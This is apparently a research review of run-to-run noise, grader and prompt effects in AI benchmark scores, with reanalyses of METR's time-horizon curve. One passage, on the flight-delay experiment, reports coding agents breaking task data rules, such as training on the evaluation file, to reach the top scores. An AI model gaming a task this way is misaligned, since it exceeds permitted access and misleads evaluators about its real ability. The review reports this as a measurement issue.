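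Ten replicates did not determine the parameter. Its posterior distribution was wide, with peaks near 2.7 and 6.4. Loeppky, Bingham and Welch (2006), in *Computer Model Calibration or Tuning in Practice*, obtained a consistent result by maximum likelihood, and argue that in the most common setting the choice of value hardly affects prediction accuracy. Higdon and colleagues' analysis did expose a defect in the simulator. The discrepancy was large and had opposite signs for 1 mm and 2 mm sheets, so they suggested investigating how it handles thickness.

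mogp-emulator suggests that this much replication should give quite precise estimates of both the noise variance and the parameters of the discrepancy. That is right for the noise. With 108 degrees of freedom, the estimated variance has a standard deviation of about 14% of its true value if the noise is normal and constant. But the discrepancy takes only 12 values in these data, however many welds the engineers make at each setting. Even if they knew all 12 exactly, and the values were independent, the estimate of the discrepancy's variance would have a standard deviation of about 41%.

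### What differs in benchmark data

All these experiments measured continuous quantities, whereas most benchmark runs pass or fail. A noise process fitted to pass/fail scores could estimate a variance above 0.25, the maximum possible for such scores. In 2020, Sung and other colleagues published a separate calibration method for binary responses in a study of cell adhesion, but the simulations above do not test it.

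The noise also varies less on most benchmarks. In the simulation with eight inputs, the variance was about 1,500 times larger at the ends than at the inputs nearest the middle. Among tasks with success rates between 5% and 95%, the variance differs by a factor of at most 5.3. Both the bias from inverse-variance weighting and the benefit of modelling unequal noise will therefore often be smaller on benchmarks than in this simulation.

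Sung and colleagues drew every simulated error independently, so their results don't show how the method performs when a server fault affects a whole batch of runs. They also assumed independent errors in their plant analysis. If the camera followed the same plants for three weeks, an unusually large plant would probably have stayed above average from one date to the next, and the method would have treated those related errors as separate evidence.

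These studies used inputs such as time, load and current, which are physical scales on which a small change usually has a small effect, and each simulated input had exactly one true value. None included an input like task length, which explains only part of an AI model's performance, so they don't show whether a smooth discrepancy would still be useful for such an input.

Sung and colleagues also tested predictions only within the range of their data, but O'Hagan looked outside it. In one of his examples, an object heats up and then cools. He fitted a slightly wrong curve with no discrepancy term to 91 observations from before time 1. He estimated that the temperature peaks at time 5.00, with a standard deviation of 0.47, but the true peak is at 2.24.

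When the machine's model included a generic discrepancy term and was calibrated on data from efforts of up to 4, more observations improved the prediction at an effort of 1.5 but not at 6. Knowing the true slope would not have been enough to correct the prediction at 6 either. The real output there is 3.0, while the uncorrected straight line predicts 3.4 with the best-fit slope and 3.9 with the true one. The best-fit slope predicts better because it is lower, which partly compensates for the friction missing from the model.

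## Measurements of how AI benchmark scores vary

The plant and weld data contain real noise, but it differs in kind from the noise in AI benchmark scores. Several groups have run AI models on the same benchmark tasks many times, so we can compare run-to-run noise with the differences between tasks. Other experiments changed something that evaluators normally hold fixed, such as the memory available to an agent, and found errors that identical reruns cannot reveal.

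### How much repetition can gain

Zhou's 15,840 runs used recent problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Each AI model wrote a Python solution in a single reply, usually at temperature 0.3, and LeetCode's judge accepted or rejected it.

Let V be the variance of an AI model's true success rate across problems, and let r̄ be its average run-to-run variance. If the N problems are a random sample from a larger pool, the average score over R runs of each problem has variance

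(V + r̄/R)/N.

Repeating runs shrinks only the second term, so even unlimited runs can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + r̄/V, which Zhou calls the variance ceiling. Zhou estimates r̄ from the scatter among the five runs of each problem. The variance of the observed pass rates overstates V by r̄/R, so Zhou subtracts that amount to estimate V.

For GPT-4.1, V is about 0.188 and r̄ about 0.055, which gives a ceiling of 1.29. The standard error of its score is 5.0 percentage points with one run per problem, 4.5 with five and 4.4 with unlimited runs. Across the 14 AI models with consistent settings, the median ceiling was 1.34 and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. Because the width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14% for the median AI model and by 23% for the model with the highest ceiling.

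The ceiling is low because few problems fall between easy and impossible for a given AI model. On average, 79.7% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs. Some of these are still noisy, since a model that solves a problem 95% of the time will usually solve it in all five runs. But problems with success rates near 50%, where repetition helps most, were rare.

All this applies when the score is used to estimate ability on problems in general. When an analyst checks a predictor on only these 99 problems, there is no task-sampling variance, and the variance of the average score is r̄/(NR). For GPT-4.1, the standard error then falls from 2.3 points with one run to 1.0 with five, and further runs keep reducing it.

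Zhou found that pooling all 495 runs of an AI model as if they were independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring AI models in the ranking were too close to separate.

### The best number of runs

More runs per problem leave less money for new problems. If a problem costs c_p to write and check, and a run costs c_r, a budget B pays for N = B/(c_p + R c_r) problems. The variance of the average score becomes

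(V + r̄/R)(c_p + R c_r)/B.

Multiplying out the numerator gives two terms that do not depend on R, a term V c_r R that grows with R, and a term r̄ c_p/R that shrinks. Their sum is smallest where the last two are equal, at

R* = √(r̄ c_p/(V c_r)).

If problems are free, it is best to run each one once. Median values from Zhou's data give an optimal number of runs per problem of R* = 0.53√(c_p/c_r), where c_p is the cost of a problem and c_r the cost of a run. A second run therefore becomes worth considering once a problem costs a few times as much as a run, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. The exact number of runs matters little. If problems were ten times more expensive than that, about 16 runs would be best, but using five would make the interval only 1.3% wider. If they were ten times cheaper, using five would make the interval 9% wider than using the best number.

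This formula minimises the error in an average score. To estimate the average gap between scores and predictions, an analyst should replace V with the variance of the gap, which excludes differences between tasks that the predictor already accounts for. If the predictor accounts for three quarters of V, R* doubles. Whatever the costs, one run per problem cannot separate V from r̄, which Zhou considers the main reason to repeat runs on this benchmark. Zhou recommends a pilot of two or three runs, but this gives only a rough answer. Estimates of the ceiling from two runs on half the problems missed the value on the other half by about 0.26 on average, while the median ceiling exceeds 1 by only 0.34.

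### Agents that take many steps

A LeetCode solution is a single reply, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps, such as reading files and running tests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much these steps add to the noise. The study combined three AI models with two scaffolds, the programs that let an AI model use tools, and ran each combination at two temperatures. Each of these 12 configurations ran ten times on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

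The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation, which is more useful because the range grows with the number of runs, was typically between 1 and 2 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by three points or more about 16% of the time. Many of the improvements that developers announce are no larger than three points.

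Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the noise. For Qwen3-32B in the simpler scaffold, the standard deviation was 0.7 points at temperature 0.6 and 1.2 points at zero, though with ten runs of each, the rise could be chance. Servers still introduce small differences, for example through rounding and the way they group requests. Two attempts usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agent then followed a different strategy. Zhou expects run-to-run noise to approach zero with the temperature, which may hold for short replies but fails for these agents. Lowering the temperature also changed the average score the evaluators were measuring. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, averaged 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero.

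If noise is independent between tasks, these standard deviations can be converted to Zhou's r̄ by multiplying the variance of the whole-benchmark score by 500. Devstral-2, with an average of 63.5% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points in the simpler scaffold, has an r̄ of 0.06 and a ceiling of about 1.35, close to Zhou's median. Qwen3-32B, with an average of 23.9% and a standard deviation of 1.4 points in the other scaffold, has an r̄ of 0.10 and a ceiling of about 2.2. Ten runs give a variance only to within about half its value, so these estimates are rough, particularly for Qwen3-32B.

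Bjarnason and colleagues' success rates over several attempts support the same conclusion more directly. Over five attempts per task, DeepSWE-preview succeeded every time on 15.5% of tasks and at least once on 52.9%, so all five outcomes were the same on about 63% of tasks, compared with 80% in Zhou's data. The figure was about 73% for Devstral-2. Repeating runs can therefore help more on this benchmark than on LeetCode problems, at least for the weaker agents.

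### Single scores and paired differences

Wang concludes that run-to-run noise is usually larger than task-sampling variance, which appears to contradict Zhou. Most of the disagreement arises because they measure different quantities. Zhou considers the score of one AI model, while Wang considers the difference between two AI models' scores on the same questions, over more than 100,000 pairs.

Subtracting one AI model's scores from another's removes the difficulty they share. For AI models A and B, the two parts of the variance of a single-run difference on one question are

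task-sampling variance: V_A + V_B − 2C, where C is the covariance of their success rates across questions;

run-to-run noise: r̄_A + r̄_B.

When two AI models are compared, the task-sampling part of the variance of their score difference is smaller the more they find the same questions hard. Their noise variances always add, because their random errors are unrelated. Zhou estimates that run-to-run noise makes up 22% of the variance of a single GPT-4.1 run. For the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the noise terms add up to 0.096. If the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.9 across problems, the task-sampling part is 0.039, so noise makes up 71% of the variance of the difference. Noise is the larger part whenever the correlation is above about 0.76.

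Wang's measurements show that combining pairing with repetition greatly reduces standard error. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, the standard error of a typical difference is about 6 points without pairing. Pairing reduces it to 4, and averaging over many answers as well reduces it to between 1 and 2. In one comparison of two training runs from the same checkpoint, the standard error from task sampling on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of that from run-to-run noise.

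Temperature accounts for part of the remaining disagreement. On CRUXEval, which asks AI models to work out what short programs do, Wang found that run-to-run noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and task-sampling variance at 0.2, while total variance stayed about the same. Wang's finding that noise is larger than task-sampling variance across benchmarks comes from temperatures of 0.7 to 1, whereas Zhou used 0.3.

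The tasks differ too. Wang approximates the success rates of an AI model with average score p by a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. This distribution divides the variance of a single run equally between noise and differences in difficulty, so Zhou's ceiling would be exactly 2 for every AI model. The highest ceiling on Zhou's LeetCode problems is 1.71, so success rates there tend to be closer to 0 or 1 than Wang's distribution implies. Wang's approximation may also overstate the noise of any one AI model, because Wang checked it by combining answers from AI models with similar overall accuracy. If one of them always answers a question correctly and another never does, the question appears to have a 50% success rate.

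Checking a predictor resembles Wang's comparison more than Zhou's. The predictor takes the place of the second AI model, but its output has no run-to-run noise. A large V does not necessarily make the residuals large, because the predictor may account for much of V. As the predictor improves, noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variance, so the analyst has more need of the noise correction.

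Wang shows on real answers why that correction matters. For pairs of AI models with 1,000 answers to each MATH500 question, Wang drew five answers per question and estimated the task-sampling variance of the difference between the models' scores. When Wang did not subtract the noise left in the five-answer averages, the estimates had a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions could not remove this error, because the noise inflated every question's contribution by about the same amount.

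### Noise also depends on the AI model

A predictor that covers several AI models needs a separate noise estimate for each, because models with similar scores can differ greatly in how consistent they are. The estimates below come from Zhou's data for the more detailed of the two prompts, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| AI model | Average score | Run-to-run variance r̄ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
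| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.011 (0.002–0.023) | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3% | 0.042 (0.025–0.062) | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 0.087 (0.064–0.110) | 1.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.055 (0.033–0.077) | 1.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.064 (0.042–0.086) | 1.71 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same average score on the same problems, but Gemini's runs vary twice as much. The gap was wider with the shorter prompt, at 0.021 for Claude and 0.071 for Gemini. Since every run either passes or fails, Gemini must have intermediate success rates on more of the problems. An analyst who calculates noise from the overall score, or uses the noise measured for another AI model with a similar score, would miss this difference.

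Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models on *DecoyCount*, a benchmark in which models count objects in 1,586 images with misleading features. They used three forms of each question, with three repeats. They report that the spread among repeats varied thirteenfold across the 18 combinations of model and question form, from 0.19 points for GPT-6-astra to 2.47 for Kimi-k3. But their table gives 0.07 and 2.52 points for the same two combinations, a thirty-six-fold range.

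Neither ratio is good evidence that the AI models differ. Each standard deviation comes from three repeats, so it has only two degrees of freedom. If all 18 combinations had the same true standard deviation, the largest estimate would still be at least 13 times the smallest about 30% of the time. Bartlett's test, a standard comparison of variances, gives a p-value of about 0.2 on the 18 standard deviations in their table. Combining the three question forms gives standard deviations of 1.1 points for Kimi-k3 and 0.4 for GPT-6-astra, but chance could still explain the differences among the six AI models (p ≈ 0.3). Zhou's data are more convincing because they include the five outcomes on each problem, while these tests use only three whole-benchmark scores per combination.

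Zhang and colleagues warn that three repeats of one configuration are too unstable to use alone, so they pool all 18 combinations into one standard deviation of 0.70 points, with 36 degrees of freedom. Pooling is sensible with so few repeats, but it would understate the noise of an AI model that is less consistent than the others. An analyst who had the original outcomes for each image could estimate a separate variance for each AI model much more precisely.

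Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions with a 50% success rate. Estimating the noise from the scatter of individual outcomes within each question, rather than from the five overall scores, reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of about 500. The gain comes from averaging over 100 questions, and it requires errors on different questions to be independent.

Noise can also be large within a single task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran three agents with each of two AI models, 52 times per pairing. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst of the six average scores. When two pairings were compared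 on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Separating the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A benchmark with many tasks averages out much of this noise. According to a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite, detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36.

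The flight-delay scores also had a long upper tail. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on the evaluation file. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores, and excluding them lowered the top score from 0.829 to 0.770. A normal distribution would fit this noise poorly. The evaluator must also decide whether to count a run that breaks the rules as a high score, count it as a failure or exclude it, because each choice defines a different true average.

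### The small repeat effect in ReasonBENCH

The variance breakdown in *ReasonBENCH* seems to contradict the findings above. *ReasonBENCH* records 30 runs of each configuration, covering 12 AI models and 10 reasoning strategies on six benchmarks. It attributes only 1.2% of the variance to "repeat effects" when comparing strategies and 0.6% when comparing AI models, so a reader could easily conclude that run-to-run noise is negligible.

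The fitted model assigns variance in a fixed order: first to the benchmarks, the systems and the interaction between them, then to the difficulty of each item and each system's performance on each item, then to repeat effects, and then to the number of tokens the system used. The repeat effects are defined within each combination of benchmark and system, so they capture how far a whole run scored above or below the others. If a system gets lucky on one question and unlucky on another in the same run, the two mostly cancel, and the repeat effect stays near zero even though both answers were noisy.

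Noise on individual questions must therefore end up mainly in the residual, the part of the variance that none of these factors explains. The residual is 24.8% of the variance for strategies and 26.7% for AI models. Some noise may also count towards token use, if failed attempts tend to be longer. In Zhou's data, run-to-run noise accounts for about 26% of the variance of single outcomes for the median AI model. The residual is thus a plausible size for run-to-run noise, although the close match is partly luck because the total variance in *ReasonBENCH* also includes differences between benchmarks and between systems.

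The repeat effect can help detect problems, such as a server fault, that shift many answers in the same run. If noise is independent across N questions, the repeat effect should be about 1/N of the total run-to-run variance. The reported shares are about 5% and 2%, which independent noise would produce with around 22 and 45 questions. On a larger benchmark, shares of this size would suggest that something had shifted many answers together.

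### Computing resources and time

An evaluator can detect an error shared by all the runs in a cell only by varying its cause. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported such an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount of computing resources, and the loosest had no limit. The model scored six points higher under the loosest setting than under the strictest (p < 0.01).

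This increase came partly from fewer infrastructure failures and partly from extra memory that let the agent solve more tasks. From the strictest setting to three times the recommended resources, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed (p = 0.40), since most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether reduced these failures by only another 1.6 percentage points, yet the score rose by almost four, because the agent could now solve tasks that needed more memory. In one task, some AI models begin by installing a large collection of Python libraries, which uses up the memory under a tight limit, while others write the necessary mathematics themselves. A tight limit would therefore create an apparent discrepancy on particular tasks for particular AI models, and rerunning under the same limit would reproduce it.

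Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench. With ten runs of each of 227 problems, the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. If those runs were as noisy as those in Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the standard error of the difference would be between 0.7 and 0.9 points, so the evidence for an effect is modest. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because of server traffic, but did not measure this formally.

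To measure these errors, an evaluator has to run the same tasks under several resource limits, and in batches at different times and on different days. The developers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to choose new limits for version 4.0, including an eight-hour time limit for every task. They also introduced version numbers that make it easier to see which results are comparable. The first number changes when evaluators need to rerun the agents, for example because resources or prompts have changed, and the second changes when they only need to regrade existing attempts. Combining scores across a change in the first number mixes different cells.

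### Training seeds

A scaling curve predicts the performance of an AI model trained with a given amount of computing power, but developers usually train only one model at each size. Training also involves chance, because a random seed sets details such as the order of the data. Every run of the finished model shares the effects of that seed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter AI model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with only three training runs, its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or training recipe.

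Kirouane and Petrocheilos had their models always choose the most likely next word, and attribute the whole spread in scores to training. But the results at temperature zero show that this setting does not guarantee identical answers. Testing each trained version several times would have shown how much of the spread came from reruns. That share was probably small, because they put the sampling error of a 1,000-question score at ±3.4 points, a standard deviation of about 1.7, and this already includes the choice of questions. The worst seed's low score was partly due to format, since that model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

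Wang's method of averaging the scatter within questions does not work for training seeds, because one seed affects the answers to many questions. The only direct way to measure the error from seeds is to retrain the AI model. Wang found that pairs of AI models that differed only in their seed had statistically significant differences more often than expected by chance on Natural Questions and less often on HellaSwag, so the seed variance measured on one benchmark may not apply to another.

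Noise estimated from the results themselves, without repeated training, can include real effects. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) trained small language models with 16 combinations of five design changes, at first using one seed for each combination. A standard method estimates the noise from the spread of the measured effects, assuming that most of the changes and their interactions do nothing. It gave a standard deviation of 0.020 for the validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Adding a second seed for each combination and a few extra repeats of one of them gave 0.0036, so most of the first estimate was real effects of the design changes, not noise. The models were very small, and the measure was loss, not a benchmark score, but an analyst who estimates noise from the residuals of a single run makes the same mistake.

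### Prompt wording

Zhang and colleagues changed the phrase "are there" to "are visible" in their counting questions, which raised the score of Gemini-3.8-flash from 32.9% to 39.6%. They ran each wording once, so some answers would have changed even if the wording had not. But 246 changed from wrong to right and only 135 from right to wrong, a difference far too large to be chance. Accuracy rose by 20 points on images with misleading printed numbers and fell by six on images that encouraged estimation. If only the first wording were tested, a predictor would appear to be wrong about particular kinds of image.

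The new wording also changes the question slightly, since an object can be there without being visible. Zhou's two prompts come closer to differing only in wording, since both ask for a correct and efficient program. On these 99 problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54.1% with the detailed prompt and 48.3% with the short one. The difference is more than three times the standard error from run-to-run noise. It is hard to attribute to noise, even allowing for its being the largest difference among 16 AI models. However, each prompt had its own batch, so a fault in one batch would look just like an effect of the prompt.

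To measure the effect of wording, an evaluator should therefore write several versions of the prompt with the same meaning and run each in more than one batch. Two versions can show that wording matters, but they give a poor estimate of the variance across all reasonable prompts, just as two runs of one task give a poor estimate of its noise.

### Graders

Evaluators can often measure grading errors with little extra work by applying a different rule to existing answers. Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, did this for a benchmark in which AI models write instructions for particle-physics software. The models either wrote the software's own commands or, in a second condition, filled in a structured form that a program converted into commands. The original grader for commands rejected answers wrapped in formatting marks, but the grader for forms removed such marks first.

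Singh and Vempati rescored 85 archived answers in each condition:

| Grading rule | Commands passed | Forms passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 2 of 85 | 72 of 85 |
| Formatting marks allowed in both | 11 of 85 | 72 of 85 |
| Formatting marks rejected in both | 2 of 85 | 20 of 85 |

Forms did much better under any consistent rule, so the benchmark's main finding still holds. But the choice of rule is crucial for a predictor of absolute success rates, because the pass rate for forms is 85% under one rule and 24% under the other. Rerunning the AI models would not show which rule is appropriate. Singh and Vempati also found that two graders had required details that the prompts never mentioned. Someone has to compare the grader with the instructions to find this kind of error.

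Graders can also add run-to-run noise. The LeetCode judge rejected 7.3% of Zhou's runs for taking too long, and the same program's running time can vary between submissions. Zhou's estimates of r̄ therefore include some noise from the judge. Submitting the same program several times would measure that noise separately.

### Close variants of a question

Even when the definition of success and the prompt template are fixed, each question is only one of many that an author could have written to test the same thing. Suppose an AI model answers 97% of a benchmark's questions correctly on a single try. If the evaluator then writes close variants so that each question has five versions, the model might answer all five correctly for only 86% of the questions.

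This drop could come from run-to-run noise or from consistent failures on particular variants, and the two matter differently for calibration. If the AI model had a 97% chance of success on every version, independent noise alone would reduce the share with five correct answers out of five to 86%. At the other extreme, the AI model might answer each version the same way every time but fail on particular variants. More runs of the original question would then never reveal those failures, and a predictor calibrated on it would overestimate performance on similar questions.

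An evaluator needs several variants of each question, and at least two runs of each variant, to separate run-to-run noise from the effect of the variants. The scatter between runs of the same variant gives the run-to-run noise. Subtracting the contribution of this noise from the variance of the variants' averages leaves the variance caused by the variants.

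## Reanalyses of METR's time-horizon model

METR publishes the outcome of every attempt behind its time horizons, so other analysts can refit its curve. The curve has two parameters for each AI model. If a task takes a human expert time t, the predicted success rate is

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

The predicted chance of success is 50% at t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by 2^β. Setting p = 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h(1/4)^(1/β). In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope β of about 0.6. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, warned in a note for METR that two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. If an AI model improves on tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve can become flatter and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

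The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each AI model typically attempts each task eight times. (METR's results page gives six.) METR chooses h and β to maximise

Σ w_i [S_i log p(t_i) + (1 − S_i) log(1 − p(t_i))],

where S_i is the observed pass rate on task i, and w_i is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family.

METR computes its error bars by randomly resampling task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refitting the curve. It repeats this many times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives this range as 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The range combines task-sampling variance with run-to-run noise, so METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* warns that it overstates how much a rerun would change the result.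 But it doesn't account for bias from a wrong formula or from errors in the human times, because every refit uses the same formula and recorded times.

The choice of tasks has a large effect on estimated horizons. When METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The software that runs the agents also changed, and it was a source of shared error. On the same tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old software than under the new.

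METR has since moved to a newer suite, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the longest horizons are now about a working week and double roughly every 3.6 months, and that most human times in the new suite are estimates. Most of the reanalyses below use the earlier suite, for which METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable. Those reanalyses are therefore more useful for judging the method than for correcting the latest figures.

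### Failures on easy tasks

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, examined how these failures affect the fit in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). He replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes and refitted the curve. Although the altered results were better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The new horizons imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. Without failures on short tasks to fit, the curve could stay high for longer and then drop more steeply.

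A few such failures are very influential because maximum likelihood weights each residual by the inverse of the variance that the curve predicts. That variance is 0.25 for a task with a predicted success rate of 50%, but only 0.001 for one at 99.9%. Maximum likelihood therefore weights a residual on the easier task 250 times as heavily as one on the harder task, whereas least squares weights them equally.

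For example, suppose an AI model passes 90% of its attempts at tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%. This error lowers the average log-likelihood per attempt about 18 times as much as if the curve predicted 60% and the AI model passed 50%, even though the curve is off by about ten points in both cases. Flattening the curve can reduce the loss. The long tasks do little to prevent this flattening, since there are few of them and none takes more than 30 hours. Barry's replacement test substantially lowered the horizon only for Opus 4.6, the AI model closest to the limit of the suite.

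A mistake in METR's code had a similar effect. Until March 2026, the fit included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

### Other curves

Barry fitted eleven alternatives to the standard curve. Some change its shape, for example by capping the success rate at 99.5% or by using a curve that approaches 100% more slowly. Others change the fitting method, to least squares or a beta-binomial likelihood. Several more are smoothing methods that assume no formula for the curve.

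For recent AI models, reasonable alternatives to METR's model lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. These changes were generally within METR's error bars, but most of the alternatives shifted the 50% horizon in the same direction, as one would expect if the standard curve has a bias and not just a large variance.

To compare the curves, Barry left out one AI model's results on one task family, fitted each curve to that model's results on the other families, and predicted the missing results. Barry repeated this for every AI model and task family and scored the predictions by squared error and log-likelihood. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best on both measures. Estimating a separate slope for each AI model apparently added more error from noise than it removed by reducing model discrepancy.

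The common slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours, 30% below the standard figure. But the test averages over tasks of all lengths, most of them much shorter than that, so it is stronger evidence for the common slope as a general predictor than for the 8.4-hour estimate.

Excluding the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, a larger effect than most of these changes of curve had. The horizon fell mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on the five public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. If so, the drop shows how much a horizon near the limit of the suite depends on a few tasks.

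### Errors in the human times

Run-to-run noise and discrepancy both affect the success rate. The time-horizon curve also has errors in its input, because nobody knows exactly how long a task takes a typical expert. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful human attempts, and usually relies on an expert's estimate when there are none. In the January 2026 suite, it had human measurements for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

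If the recorded time for a task is e^u times the true time, the predicted log-odds of success change by βu in every run. Reducing this error therefore requires better human times, not more runs of the AI model. The residuals it produces look just like those from model discrepancy.

METR's March analysis estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of the true time, and that about 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. If three attempts are averaged, 80% of the averages should be within a factor of about 1.8.

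These errors can bias the horizons even if they are equally likely to be in either direction. They mix easier and harder tasks at each recorded length, which flattens the fitted curve. The longest recorded times are also likely to include many overestimates. Both effects tend to raise the 50% horizon of an AI model near the limit of the suite, and the flattening lowers 80% horizons more generally. As a simple check, Barry capped all task times at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by 10 to 15%.

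Barry also used a method known as SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the unknown errors from the data, but an analyst can add more of them and see what happens:

1. Multiply each recorded time by a random error whose log-variance is λ times that of the existing error. Barry used a log-variance of 0.78²/n for a task with n successful human attempts and 1.05² for an expert estimate.
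2. Refit the curve to 200 such datasets for each of several values of λ.
3. Fit the trend horizon(λ) = horizon(0) × exp(bλ).
4. Set λ = −1, which extends the trend back to where the total error would be zero.

The table shows the corrected 50% horizons for Opus 4.6. The uncorrected figures follow from the percentage changes that Barry reports.

| Curve | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
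| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Logistic with common slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

The correction brings the four curves much closer together. It hardly changes the common-slope estimate, perhaps because errors near the limit of the suite cannot by themselves flatten one AI model's curve when all the curves share a slope. This stability is another reason to prefer a common slope.

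Barry concludes that the correction would lower the standard estimate by 25 to 40% on average, but its size is very uncertain. In the simulations that doubled the error variance, the horizon increased by anywhere from 0 to 150%, so Barry can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. The last step also assumes that the exponential trend continues into a range with no data.

Kwa had written two months earlier that adding random errors to the human times had little effect on METR's results. The two findings are compatible because Kwa was mainly interested in the growth trend, which covers task lengths that differ by a factor of about 10,000, and Barry found no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of AI models before Claude Opus 4.5.

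SIMEX assumes that errors average out, so it does not correct errors that all point in one direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a failure suggests that the task takes longer than the successful attempts imply. METR leaves failures out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Including failures raises the horizon while Barry's correction lowers it, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

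Growth rates are more robust. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect it. An error that grows with task length would affect it, for example if METR gave the harder tasks to faster workers, making the recorded times too short for those tasks in particular. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the necessary data.

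### Tasks of equal length that differ in difficulty

Even perfectly accurate human completion times would leave a large discrepancy, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

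The repeated runs make it possible to separate noise from discrepancy here. This calculation assumes six runs per task. Even if every task in the mixed group had three passes and three failures, the average within-task variance would be only about 0.10. With a success rate near 50%, the total variance is 0.25, so at least 0.15 comes from stable differences between tasks. The curve predicts a rate fairly close to 50% for all of them, so its typical error on a single task is at least 39 percentage points. The noise in a six-run average is at most about 13 points.

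Errors in the human times can explain only part of this. Even if all these tasks had expert estimates instead of measured times, errors as large as Barry found would produce a typical miss of about 14 points with a slope of 0.6, or 19 points with a slope of 0.9. Barry's beta-binomial curve also set the variance of the success rates to a tenth of p(1 − p), which is 0.025 at a prediction of 50%, while the GPT-5 results suggest a variance of 0.15 or more.

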